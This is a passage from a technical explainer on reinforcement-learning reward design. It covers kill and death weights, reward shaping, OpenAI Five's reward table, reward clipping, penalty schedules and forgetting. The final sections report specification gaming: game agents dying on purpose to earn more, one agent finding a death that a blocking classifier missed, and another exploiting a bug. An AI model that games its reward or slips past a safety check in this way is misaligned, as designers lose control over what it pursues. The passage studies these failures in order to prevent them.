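To apply the rule to kills, let Φ be the number of kills so far in the episode, and ignore discounting. Each kill raises Φ by 1 and earns the agent 1 point. If the agent makes n kills, Φ drops from n to 0 on the last step and the agent loses n points. Its total reward is therefore the same as it would have been without the kill reward, whether it died or delivered the package.

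An agent keeps the points from an ordinary kill reward even if it dies afterwards, which changes the task. Suppose one opponent remains in the arena. The agent's expected return is 70 if it holds back and 80 if it kills the opponent, because killing the opponent makes the way to the exit safer. An attack either succeeds or kills the agent, and the terminal penalty for death is 50. The table gives the highest risk of death at which attacking is worthwhile.

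| Kill reward (K) | Agent keeps it after death | Agent gives it back at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 7.7% |

If the agent has to give back the kill reward K, the break-even risk no longer depends on K, and a kill is worth only what it adds to the mission. In the arena table, a kill reward of 50 that the agent kept gave the fighter a higher expected return than the courier. If the agent has to give the reward back, the fighter's expected return is 10 and the courier's is 70, however large K is.

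With discounting, the shaping reward includes a small penalty at each step for the kills an agent already has. At γ = 0.99, an agent with 10 kills receives 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 at each step in which nothing happens. Unlike the time penalty that made dying attractive, this one gives the agent no reason to die, because the discounted loss is the same either way. The agent loses 10 points at once if it dies, and 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points over time if it lives forever.

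Shaping adds nothing to the agent's overall return, but it can still speed up learning because the agent gets the reward at the moment of the kill. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects shaping to the agent's initial estimates of how good its actions are. An agent that receives points for kills learns much like one that starts with higher estimates for states with more kills and then corrects them through experience. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the equivalence was established for algorithms that store their values in a table. It shouldn't be assumed for neural networks, which most game-playing agents use.

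If the belief is close to the truth, there is little left to correct. Klassen's slides point out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, because the remaining values to be learned are then all zero. Ng and colleagues constructed potentials that approximate this from distances and subgoals, and report that they substantially reduced learning time. In one grid world, the agent had to visit four flags in order and then a goal. The potential was

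Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t,

where n is the number of flags visited and t is a rough estimate of the number of steps the journey takes. Since each step cost 1, each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the journey's estimated cost. The same reasoning suggests how to set a kill reward. If killing an opponent raises the arena agent's expected return from 70 to 80, its potential should rise by about 10.

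The number of kills is a poor potential if kills don't bring the agent closer to success. An agent that has killed five opponents and has 1% of its health left may be less likely to deliver the package than it was at the start. A better potential would fall as the agent loses health, so a kill could bring a negative reward if the agent lost a lot of health in the fight.

Giving the reward back also removes information about how close a failed episode came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that if only the goal brings a reward and the potential is zero at every ending, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. An agent that almost reached the exit scores no better than one that died at the entrance. The paper therefore leaves the final potentials in place, which speeds up learning but loses the guarantee that shaping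 won't change the optimal policy. This trade is reasonable when failure only wastes time. When failure means death, the leftover potential can offset the terminal penalty, as it did for the agent killed at the exit.

### OpenAI Five's rewards for killing and dying

Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards of OpenAI Five loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantees did not apply. The team chose the weights once, at the start of the project, from its members' knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. The main ones were:

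| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gained it |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | The hero that gained it |
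| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |

The reward for a kill is negative, but killing still pays off overall because the game gives the killer gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own. Berner and colleagues explain that the rewards for gold and experience were very high, so they used the −0.6 to reduce the total. If a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience points, the killer receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience, minus 0.6 for the kill, for a total of 1.8. With a weight of zero for the kill, the total would be 2.4.

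Dying is also more expensive than the −1 suggests, because the hero loses its health. The reward depends on a curve that makes the last part of a hero's health worth the most. If x is the fraction of health left, its value before multiplying by 2 is

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2.

A hero loses 0.56 points when its health falls from full to half, and 1.44 when it falls from half to zero. A hero killed from full health therefore loses 2 points for its health and 1 for dying, or 3 in total. A hero already at a tenth of its health loses only another 1.44 points by dying. Dead heroes return to the game after a delay, so dying takes away only part of their remaining playing time. If the health reward also counts the return to full health, a hero regains the 2 points when it returns.

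The system subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's own reward, so that the two teams' rewards add up to zero. A setting called team spirit, τ, determines how much heroes share their rewards. At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own, and at τ = 1 the team splits them equally. τ rose from 0.3 to 1 during training.

Together, these rules determine how likely a hero must be to win for a duel to be worthwhile. Suppose two heroes at full health fight until one dies, the winner is unhurt, and nothing after the fight matters.

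| Team spirit (τ) | Reward for winning the duel | Reward for losing it | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | −3.36 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 1.97 | −2.64 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 50% |

At τ = 0, the winner's reward of 2.40 is its own 1.8 plus 0.6, which is a fifth of what the loser lost. Replacing the −0.6 for a kill with zero would lower the chance of winning needed to justify the duel from 58% to 54%. At τ = 1, the weight on kills has no effect on the duel, because one team's gain is the other's loss and every hero shares it equally. The weight then matters only when heroes choose between fighting and something else, such as attacking a tower.

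The balance also shifts during a game. Heroes become far more powerful over time and collect more rewards, so the system multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each 10 minutes played. The basic penalty for dying is a fifth of the reward for winning at the start, but only about 4% of it after 30 minutes. The reward for destroying barracks starts out larger than the reward for winning, but falls to 1.3 points after 30 minutes. Berner and colleagues explain that without this adjustment, training would have concentrated on the late game, where the rewards were largest.

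To test whether the agents needed all these rewards, Berner and colleagues trained a small version that received a reward only for winning or losing. They lengthened its horizon from 180 seconds to an hour because, for most of a game, the shorter horizon would not have reached the end. This version reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale that estimates skill from game results, and consistently beat a hand-written program rated 100. It needed much more experience than the version with intermediate rewards. After watching its games, the researchers judged that it played less well early in a game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end.

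Intermediate rewards were therefore not essential for learning to play reasonably well, although they saved a lot of training. They also didn't keep the full system, OpenAI Five, from pursuing victory, since it won 99.4% of its 7,257 public games. The rewards were for things that usually help a team win, and one of these, destroying buildings, is necessary to win. The test removed all the intermediate rewards at once and also changed the horizon, so it doesn't show which of the weights mattered.

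### Why agents with a large kill reward avoided fighting

In Dota 2, a kill leads to further opportunities, whereas in Fanti's survival arena it could end the episode and with it the survivor's own reward. That reward has four parameters, for being alive, being dead, killing and dying:

R = r_alive (if alive) or r_dead (if dead) + r_kill × number of kills + r_death (on the step the agent dies).

Fanti combined them into three levels of "competitiveness". The results below are for two agents, each fighting for itself.

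| Setting | r_alive | r_dead | r_kill | r_death | Episode ends when | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both are dead | Attacked opponents within reach |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | One is left | Avoided hurting each other |
| High | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | One is left | Inconsistent, with kills close to 0 |

The setting with the lowest nominal competitiveness led to the most kills in these two-agent games, although the agents didn't seek each other out. Kills in that setting carried neither a reward nor a penalty.

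The medium setting gave both agents a reason not to fight, although it was meant to make them compete. The loser's return was only 1 point lower than the winner's, while every extra step gave both agents 1 point. In the version without boxes, the agents, which Fanti calls "pacifist", used their weapons constantly when no opponent was in range but almost stopped when one was.

At the high setting, most episodes went one of three ways. In some, one agent killed the other early, which led to low rewards. In others, the agents left each other alone until the shrinking safe zone forced them out, which led to high rewards. In a third group, they died because they did not follow the zone.

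Fanti trained the agents with γ = 0.99, and this makes the rewards for killing and surviving balance almost perfectly. Killing an opponent at once brings 100. If the agent can safely survive for T steps and then make the kill, it earns

100(1 − γᵀ) + 100γᵀ = 100.

The result is the same for any T, so an agent that is certain to win gains nothing by hurrying, and any risk of losing makes waiting better.

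If two equally matched agents fight at once, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0. If they instead avoid fighting for T steps, until the zone kills one of them at random and the other survives without earning a kill, the expected value is 100 − 150γᵀ, which is positive when T is above about 40. Avoiding a fight for 100 steps has an expected value of 45 points, so an agent would need a 73% chance of winning to prefer fighting at once.

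By the same calculation, the reward for even a risk-free kill has to exceed r_alive/(1 − γ) = 100 before the agent gains by killing sooner, the same threshold as for the delivery reward when the arena agent had a survival bonus. If the fight is even and dying carries a penalty of 100, the kill reward has to exceed 300. Fanti suggests either raising the kill reward or dropping it and relying on indirect competition for space. Another remedy would be to let the episode continue after a kill.

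In games between two teams of two, the agents almost always attacked opponents within reach, even at the medium setting. Teammates shared their rewards, and a team could continue after one member died. At the low and medium settings, one agent on each team often died early by standing outside the safe zone, which did not directly reduce the team's return. Returns at these settings peaked after about 4 million steps of training and then fell, as the agents spread out and followed the zone less reliably. Fanti suspects they had learned to treat being near other agents as dangerous. Training lasted only 10 million steps, so longer runs might have produced different behaviour, especially in the final phase when the safe zone disappears.

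### Published weights in Doom and air-combat simulators

Several published environments, including ViZDoom's "Defend the Center" and EnvPool's version of Doom, reward a kill and penalize a death by similar amounts. With EnvPool's weights of 1 and −0.75, an agent with no future rewards to lose would accept up to a 57% risk of death when attempting a kill, compared with 50% under weights of equal size. If dying also lost it future rewards worth five kills, these limits would fall to 14.8% and 14.3%, so the exact ratio between the kill and death weights would hardly matter.

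Air-combat simulators use the same kinds of terms. *Light Aircraft Game* (Cao, 2025) lists a reward of 200 for shooting down an opponent and −200 for being shot down or for crashing. A posture reward depends on the aircraft's orientation and distance relative to the opponent, and two penalties for flying unsafely low each range from −1 to 0. An aircraft that received both penalties in full at every step would lose 200 points in 100 steps, as many as it would lose by crashing. Small penalties can therefore weaken the incentive to avoid a large one if they last long enough.

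In the missile task, the best average reward was 1,090. Killing both opponents earns each aircraft at most 400 points, so kills contribute at most 800, even if both aircraft are credited with both kills and the score adds up their rewards. Some of the 1,090 points must therefore have come from the smaller posture reward. Cao compares the algorithms by their rewards, but a higher total doesn't necessarily mean more victories.

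Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, combine four terms for two-against-two simulated engagements:

r = r_combat + α·r_adv + β·r_threat + r_bound.

The team shares the combat term, which covers winning, losing, kills and deaths. The advantage term depends on the angle and distance to the nearest opponent. The threat term is negative while a missile is approaching, and the last term penalises leaving the permitted area. Because the advantage term is positive at every step, it also acts as a small survival bonus and may give an agent a reason to delay the kill that ends the episode. The term is at most 1 per step, so a guaranteed kill is worth making at once if the kill and the victory together bring more than α/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues report an 87% win rate, which is better evidence that the agents still pursued victory than a high reward would be.

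Some simulators let users set the reward weights. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) uses a weighted sum of separate terms, including survival, attack outcomes and the final result. Setting a weight to zero switches off its term. The software can also show how much each term contributed, which would reveal an agent that earns most of its reward from something other than winning.

### Making an agent aggressive or cautious

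Since the weights affect how much danger is worthwhile, a designer can use them to produce different playing styles from the same game. The arena agent's three policies show how this works. With a mission reward of 100 and no per-step reward, their expected returns are:

- fighter: 40 + 3K − 0.6D
- courier: 80 + K − 0.2D
- hider: −0.02D

The fighter beats the courier when K exceeds 20 + 0.2D, and the courier beats the hider when K exceeds 0.18D − 80. This gives the following ranges for the kill reward K:

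| Terminal penalty (D) | Hides | Delivers | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Never | Below 30 | Above 30 |
| 200 | Never | Below 60 | Above 60 |
| 1,000 | Below 100 | 100 to 220 | Above 220 |

A designer who wants a more aggressive agent has to know which range the current weights fall in. At D = 50, raising K from 10 to 25 has no effect, but raising it from 25 to 35 switches the agent from the courier policy to the fighter policy and increases its risk of death from 20% to 60%. The change is abrupt because there are only three policies to choose from. An agent that can vary its behaviour more finely may change more gradually.

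In Fanti's two-agent experiments, agents trained in the same arena learned different styles, attacking under one setting and staying peaceful under another. But the settings differed in both the rewards and the rule for ending an episode, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the reward weights.

A single set of weights fixes the relative value of kills and deaths for the whole mission, even though a sensible agent might need to fight in one situation and escape in another. In principle, one policy can learn to do both, because V changes with the situation. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) instead train separate fighting and escaping policies for each of two types of simulated aircraft. A higher-level policy, trained on the mission's targets, chooses between them. An observer can therefore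 see whether the agent is using its fighting or escaping policy, but the designer still has to decide how the higher-level policy should weigh success against losses.

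## How training changes the balance that the weights set

The break-even formulas and the arena tables describe an agent that has found the best policy for its rewards. A trained agent may take more or less risk than that, because many algorithms alter the rewards before learning from them, and because an agent learns only from the situations it encounters, which change as it improves.

### Clipping and rescaling rewards

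DQN, the algorithm behind much of the early work on Atari games, clips rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. One reason is that scores vary greatly between games, and so do the sizes of the learning updates. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that doubling the values a network has to predict quadruples the updates to its lower layers. Updates that suit one game can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

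Clipping also erases the designer's ratios. If a kill is worth 1 and a death −100, an agent with no future rewards to lose should refuse any attack with more than about a 1% risk of death. After clipping, the two rewards are equal and opposite, so it accepts any risk below 50%. Applied to the arena agent (with c = 0), clipping has this effect:

| Rewards | Fighter | Courier | Hider |
|---|---|---|---|
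| M = 100, K = 10, D = 50 | 40 | **80** | −1 |
| M = 100, K = 10, D = 1,000 | −530 | −110 | **−20** |
| Either of these after clipping | **2.8** | 1.6 | −0.02 |

Clipping cuts all large rewards and penalties to the same size, so the designer who wanted a courier and the designer who put survival first both get a fighter. Rewards and penalties smaller than 1 keep their value, so small penalties weigh more heavily against the clipped rewards. In the earlier example with a time penalty of 0.1 per step, clipping the delivery reward from 10 to 1 makes dying at once better than walking to the exit when the exit is more than 9 steps away. Without clipping, the exit would have to be more than 68 steps away.

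Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran into this limit in *Trial without Error*. They wanted to penalize Atari agents for causing a "catastrophe", such as shooting their own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, by more than the agents could gain from it. Their Space Invaders agent used clipped rewards, so they could not make the penalty large enough.

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to remove the need for reward clipping. It subtracts a running average from the values the network is trained to predict and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, converted back to the original scale, stay the same. Pop-Art scales all rewards by the same factor, so it preserves the ratios between them.

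In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth up to 1,600 points, much more than a pellet. The agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, a safer strategy that scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within about a dozen seconds. Clipping happened to offset this short horizon. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games, so neither method clearly scored better overall.

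Later algorithms rescale rewards in several ways, and not all of them preserve the balance between risk and reward:

- **Dividing by one number.** Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, divide the network's prediction errors by a number calculated from the rewards, the returns and how often episodes end. Implementations of PPO, a widely used algorithm, typically divide returns by their standard deviation. Both methods keep the ratios.
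- **Compressing large values.** Agent57, which plays the full set of Atari games, learns approximately the square root of each value. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, tested a logarithmic version in PPO. It helped greatly on Atari when rewards were unclipped, but ordinary clipping still did slightly better.
- **Splitting rewards by size.** Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, split each reward into parts between −1 and 1, learn a value for each part and recombine them. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, with weights of 1, 2 and 4.

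Compression can make an agent take more risks when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a successful attack is worth 10, a fatal one −100 and holding back 0. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the risk of death is below 10/110, or 9.1%. The compression function is approximately √(|x| + 1) − 1 with the sign of x kept, which turns 10 into 2.3 and −100 into −9.0. A network that learns the average of these compressed values will favour attacking until the risk reaches 2.3/11.4, or about 20%. The distortion should matter less in PPO, which evaluates actions mainly by the rewards that followed them.

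Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of returns has a different drawback, because a rare, large penalty can make the other rewards very small. If a kill is worth 1 and 1% of episodes end with a penalty of 1,000 for dying, the standard deviation is about 100, so the reward for a kill shrinks to 0.01. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent may learn to avoid death long before it learns to fight.

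Dann and Thangarajah observed a similar problem with large positive rewards. Their game "Ponglantis" starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis, where rewards are roughly 1,000 times larger, once the player scores 10 points. The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong stage, probably because the first large rewards shrank the learning signal from Pong. Splitting the rewards let their own agent get much further.

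### Why a large penalty can teach an agent to stand still

An agent starts training with almost no skill, so nearly every attempt at a dangerous task ends in death. Suppose that the arena agent can head for the exit, where it either delivers the package (M = 100) or dies, or stay where it is for a return of 0. If it succeeds with probability p, heading for the exit is better when

100p > D(1 − p), or p > D/(100 + D).

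| Terminal penalty (D) | Success rate at which trying beats waiting |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

With D = 50, a skilled agent that succeeds 80% of the time earns 70 on average. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time earns −42.5 on average, so training makes it less likely to try again. It then gets too little practice to reach the 33% success rate above which trying earns more than waiting, and it learns to wait even though the optimal policy is to deliver the package.

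Collision penalties have produced this result in practice. *IMAGINE* (2026) trained simulated agents to explore indoor spaces together. Each collision ended the episode with a penalty of 3, which was meant to improve navigation, but the agents learned to stay still. Many smaller penalties can have the same effect. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a four-legged robot that could learn to ignore its commanded speed and stand still, which kept several of its penalties low. In ROSARL's lava grid, large fixed penalties slowed learning.

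A common remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves. In the example, a penalty of 5 makes trying worthwhile at a 5% success rate, and the designer can safely raise it to 50 once the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. The Solo12 researchers used the reward

r = r_vel − k · r_pen,

where r_vel rewards following the commanded speed, r_pen adds up the penalties, and k rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The robot first learns to walk in any manner and then to walk well. Unlike a permanent cut in the penalty, the schedule ends with the weights the designer wanted.

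Schedules also have drawbacks. *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a collision penalty only after the agent had learned the task without one, then raised it gradually. According to the paper, this makes the targets for the agent's value estimates noisy, because the penalty for the same collision keeps changing.

Habits learned in the early phase can also persist after the rewards change. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained simulated pedestrians first with a simple penalty for speeding and then with a reward for saving energy. In one scenario, this order led to high success rates early on, which lasted after the switch. In another, where pedestrians had to cross the path of a car, they learned in the first phase to hurry across in front of it and later had difficulty changing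 to a more efficient way of crossing. An agent trained on a schedule can therefore take more risks than its final weights justify.

An agent may also learn to crash early rather than become timid. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trained a robot arm to reach a goal among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, a policy without the paper's extra safety term ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes. The researchers treat this as a failure to learn and let the arm pass through the pillars for a penalty instead. But the reward may have encouraged the crashes. The arm loses points at every step for its distance from the goal, plus a fixed step penalty, while the default collision penalty is only 0.2. If the preliminary runs used similar weights, crashing early would have stopped these losses for a small penalty,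 as it did for the arena agent with a time penalty.

### Agents that forget how they died

An agent that has learned to avoid death can later start dying again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned from data it no longer receives. As the agent improves, it meets danger less often, and its estimates for dangerous situations drift until it enters those situations again.

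DQN learns from random samples of a replay buffer, which often stores the agent's last million steps. If the agent dies once every 10,000 steps, the buffer contains about 100 deaths, and a sample of 32 steps includes one about 0.3% of the time. If the agent improves to one death every 2 million steps, the buffer contains no deaths about 60% of the time. During those times, increasing the terminal penalty makes no difference, because there are no deaths in the buffer to apply it to.

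Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game called Adventure Seeker. The player's position on a hill runs from 0 to 1, and each step moves it left or right by about 0.01, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the player's position, so it is higher near the top. If the player goes past either edge, it falls and the episode ends. A good policy climbs when low and retreats when close to the top. DQN learned this quickly, but with further training it began always moving right and went over the edge.

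Saunders and colleagues tested whether forgetting was the cause. In their version of Pong, a catastrophe occurred whenever the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen. The penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 points, yet agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. The researchers then took an agent that had mastered the game and measured how often it attempted a catastrophe with learning on or off, and with the agent either sampling actions from its policy or always taking the most probable one.

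| Catastrophes attempted per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

There is strong evidence that continued learning caused the catastrophes, although it covers only one simple kind of catastrophe. Switching learning off reduced the rate of catastrophes, both when the agent sampled its actions and when it always took the most probable one. If chance in sampling had been the main cause, always taking the most probable action would have helped, but it made things worse while learning continued. The probability of taking a catastrophic action also kept varying during training, from one in a billion to 0.3.

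### A learned fear of danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate the probability F that a state will lead to death within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The algorithm keeps the states that preceded each death in a separate buffer and never discards them. Half of the second network's training examples come from this buffer and half from safe states, however rare deaths have become. The agent's value estimates then move towards

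r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear. The agent pays for approaching danger, so it gets a warning before it dies.

In Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a radius of 5 sometimes failed because the warning came too late for the agent to recover, so the researchers used 20. They also tried sampling deaths more often from the ordinary replay buffer, which did no better than plain DQN. In all their experiments, they raised λ gradually from 0 because strong fear was more stable that way.

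The results on Atari were less clear. Intrinsic fear raised scores in all three games tested and reduced deaths in Asteroids. In Seaquest, agents died about as often as they did without it, so fewer deaths don't explain the higher score. Lipton and colleagues suggest that these agents may have learned to accept deaths in exchange for points.

Fear can also make an agent too timid. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a share ε of its time in dangerous states, Lipton and colleagues prove that an accurate fear signal lowers the average reward per step by at most λε. With their Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 2%, the loss is at most 0.01. They used λ = 40 in Adventure Seeker, where the same ε would give a limit of 0.8, which guarantees little. The limit is also weak for an arena agent whose only route to the exit passes armed opponents, because even its best policy spends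 much of its time in danger.

In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tested a fear signal that doesn't require the agent to die first. They trained a network on 38 short sequences that approached a fatal area and 38 that did not. A PPO agent then had up to 150 steps per episode to reach a goal along a pavement without stepping into the road. It received a penalty whenever the similarity between its recent movements and the dangerous sequences exceeded a chosen threshold.

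Agents trained without the fear penalty lasted 115 steps on average. With a threshold low enough to penalise even a slight resemblance to danger, they lasted 129. With a high threshold, they lasted 108 but found the goal more often. An older version of the method, which judged single images, gave a small penalty at almost every step. This worked like a time penalty, and episodes shortened to 61 steps. Fear hardly helped agents do the task. Average task rewards stayed at about 0.001 or below in every version, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy.

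### Keeping old experience

A simpler approach is to keep examples of danger in the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. SAC, which had a replay buffer of a million steps, kept its earlier skills as long as enough examples of them remained in the buffer. PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, showed signs of forgetting after each change of task. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that small buffers made forgetting severe and unstable, but that overly large ones slowed learning by bringing back outdated experience.

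The contents of the buffer also matter. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), language models that kept training on their own earlier correct answers forgot less in seven of eight settings. That method saves successes, but an agent that has to avoid death also needs examples of failure.

In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), the agent still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, so the researchers saved the starting points of failed episodes and sometimes started new episodes from them. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve, possibly because the restarts made danger seem more common than it was. That makes an agent too careful if it has to guess where hazards are, though it should not change the behavior of an agent that can observe every hazard.

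*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found that current algorithms designed for safety also tend to forget a lot when conditions change. A method that combined a safety cost with protection for previously learned network weights had the lowest cost in one comparison but also earned less reward.

### Noisy learning from rare, large penalties

Even an agent that forgets nothing has trouble learning from a rare accident with a huge penalty. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car whose return is −r if it has an accident, which happens with probability p, and between −1 and 1 otherwise. Accidents lower the expected return by about pr, so r must be much larger than 1/p to outweigh the other rewards. The variance of the return is then roughly pr².

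If the designer sets r to 10/p, so that accidents cost 10 points per episode on average, the standard deviation is about 10/√p:

| Probability of an accident | Penalty (r) | Standard deviation of the return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

The learning signal becomes noisier as the car becomes safer. If the car has one accident per 10,000 episodes, about 90% of 1,000-episode batches contain no accident. Updates from these batches favour whatever earns the small rewards, such as overtaking faster. A batch with an accident produces a far larger update, which may penalise harmless actions that happened to precede the accident. The agent can therefore take too many risks for long periods and then suddenly become too cautious.

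Value estimates also get worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a network to output numbers that were usually at most 1,023, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Ordinary training needed very small updates to stay stable on the large examples, so it learned almost nothing between them. Pop-Art could use updates ten times as large.

A designer can reduce the noise by collecting more dangerous experience and reweighting the examples to compensate. Suppose 1% of situations are dangerous but they make up half of the training data. To keep the original balance, each dangerous example gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average update stays the same, but it depends on many small contributions from dangerous situations instead of a few large ones. *Actor-Critic with Active Importance Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to individual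 actions, choosing a data-collecting policy that reduces the variance of the updates.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) further trained robots that already performed well and so rarely failed. They trained a small network to predict failures, collected more data in the situations it rated as risky, and approximately corrected for the resulting imbalance. Failure rates fell by 59–67% in walking and object-handling tasks and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. These figures compare the final system with the original policy, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the focus on risky situations.

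Adding examples of danger to a training set can leave less room for examples of everything else. In a simple classification test, He and colleagues compared two training sets of 110 examples. One covered ten kinds of exceptional case and one kind of ordinary case, and the other did the reverse. Training on the first set gave 77% accuracy on the exceptional cases missing from the second, while training on the second gave 45%. On ordinary cases, however, the first set gave only 71% accuracy, while the second gave 92%. Their robot system therefore keeps the original policy alongside the specially trained one and uses the predicted risk to choose between them.

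## Agents that exploit badly weighted rewards

An agent that crashes or hides may have trained badly, or it may have trained well and learned that this behaviour earns more reward than the one the designer intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collected around 60 examples of the second problem. They attribute these to how designers specified the tasks, not to the learning algorithms. When the fault lies in the weights, comparing the returns of the learned and intended behaviours shows which weight was wrong.

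### Deaths that cost too little

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders and colleagues describe a known exploit in which agents learn to die at the right moment to return to an earlier point in level 1. They score better there than on level 2, which they learn slowly.

Let V₁ be the value of replaying level 1 with one life fewer, and V₂ the value of carrying on to level 2. Dying is the better choice when γV₁ − D > γV₂, or

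**D < γ(V₁ − V₂).**

An agent that dies usually loses future reward, but here it earns more by dying and replaying level 1 than by continuing to level 2. Without a penalty for losing a life, even a small difference in reward is enough to favor dying. If the replay is worth 3,000 points and level 2 is worth 1,000 to an agent that plays it badly, the penalty has to exceed about 2,000 to make dying the worse choice. The gap would shrink if the agent got better at level 2, but it gets little practice there if it keeps dying on level 1. Saunders and colleagues call the exploit a local optimum in which no human player would get stuck.

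In one experiment, the penalty for dying on level 1 exceeded the best return of a whole episode by 15,000 points, so an agent could never gain by dying. Agents died much less often than without any intervention, but the death rate did not appear to fall to zero. At random times, an agent got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly. Because these deaths brought large losses, they point to a problem in training rather than in the weights.

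In another experiment, a trained classifier blocked actions it predicted would be fatal. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to die that the classifier failed to detect: it moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The agent still gained from any death the classifier missed, because replaying level 1 was worth more than going on.

MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* describes a similar trick in Q*bert. The program learned by evolution strategies, which mutate a policy and keep the changes that work. It progressed through the game by carefully planned suicides and found a software bug that gave it points. A high enough penalty for dying would outweigh the reward gained from the suicides, but the program would still be rewarded for exploiting the bug.

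### Time penalties that make crashing attractive

In a widely shared Chinese example, a simulated wolf had to catch sheep. It gained 10 points for catching a sheep and lost 1 point for hitting a rock and 0.1 for every second. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf got worse at catching sheep during training and learned to kill itself by running into a rock.

Suppose that a chase lasts T seconds and succeeds with probability p. Without discounting, crashing at once is better when 10p − 0.1T < −1, or

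**p < 0.01T − 0.1.**

With 20-second chases, the wolf should crash if it catches a sheep less than 10% of the time. With 60-second chases, that threshold rises to 50%. A beginner could easily fall below either threshold, but a skilled wolf would not.

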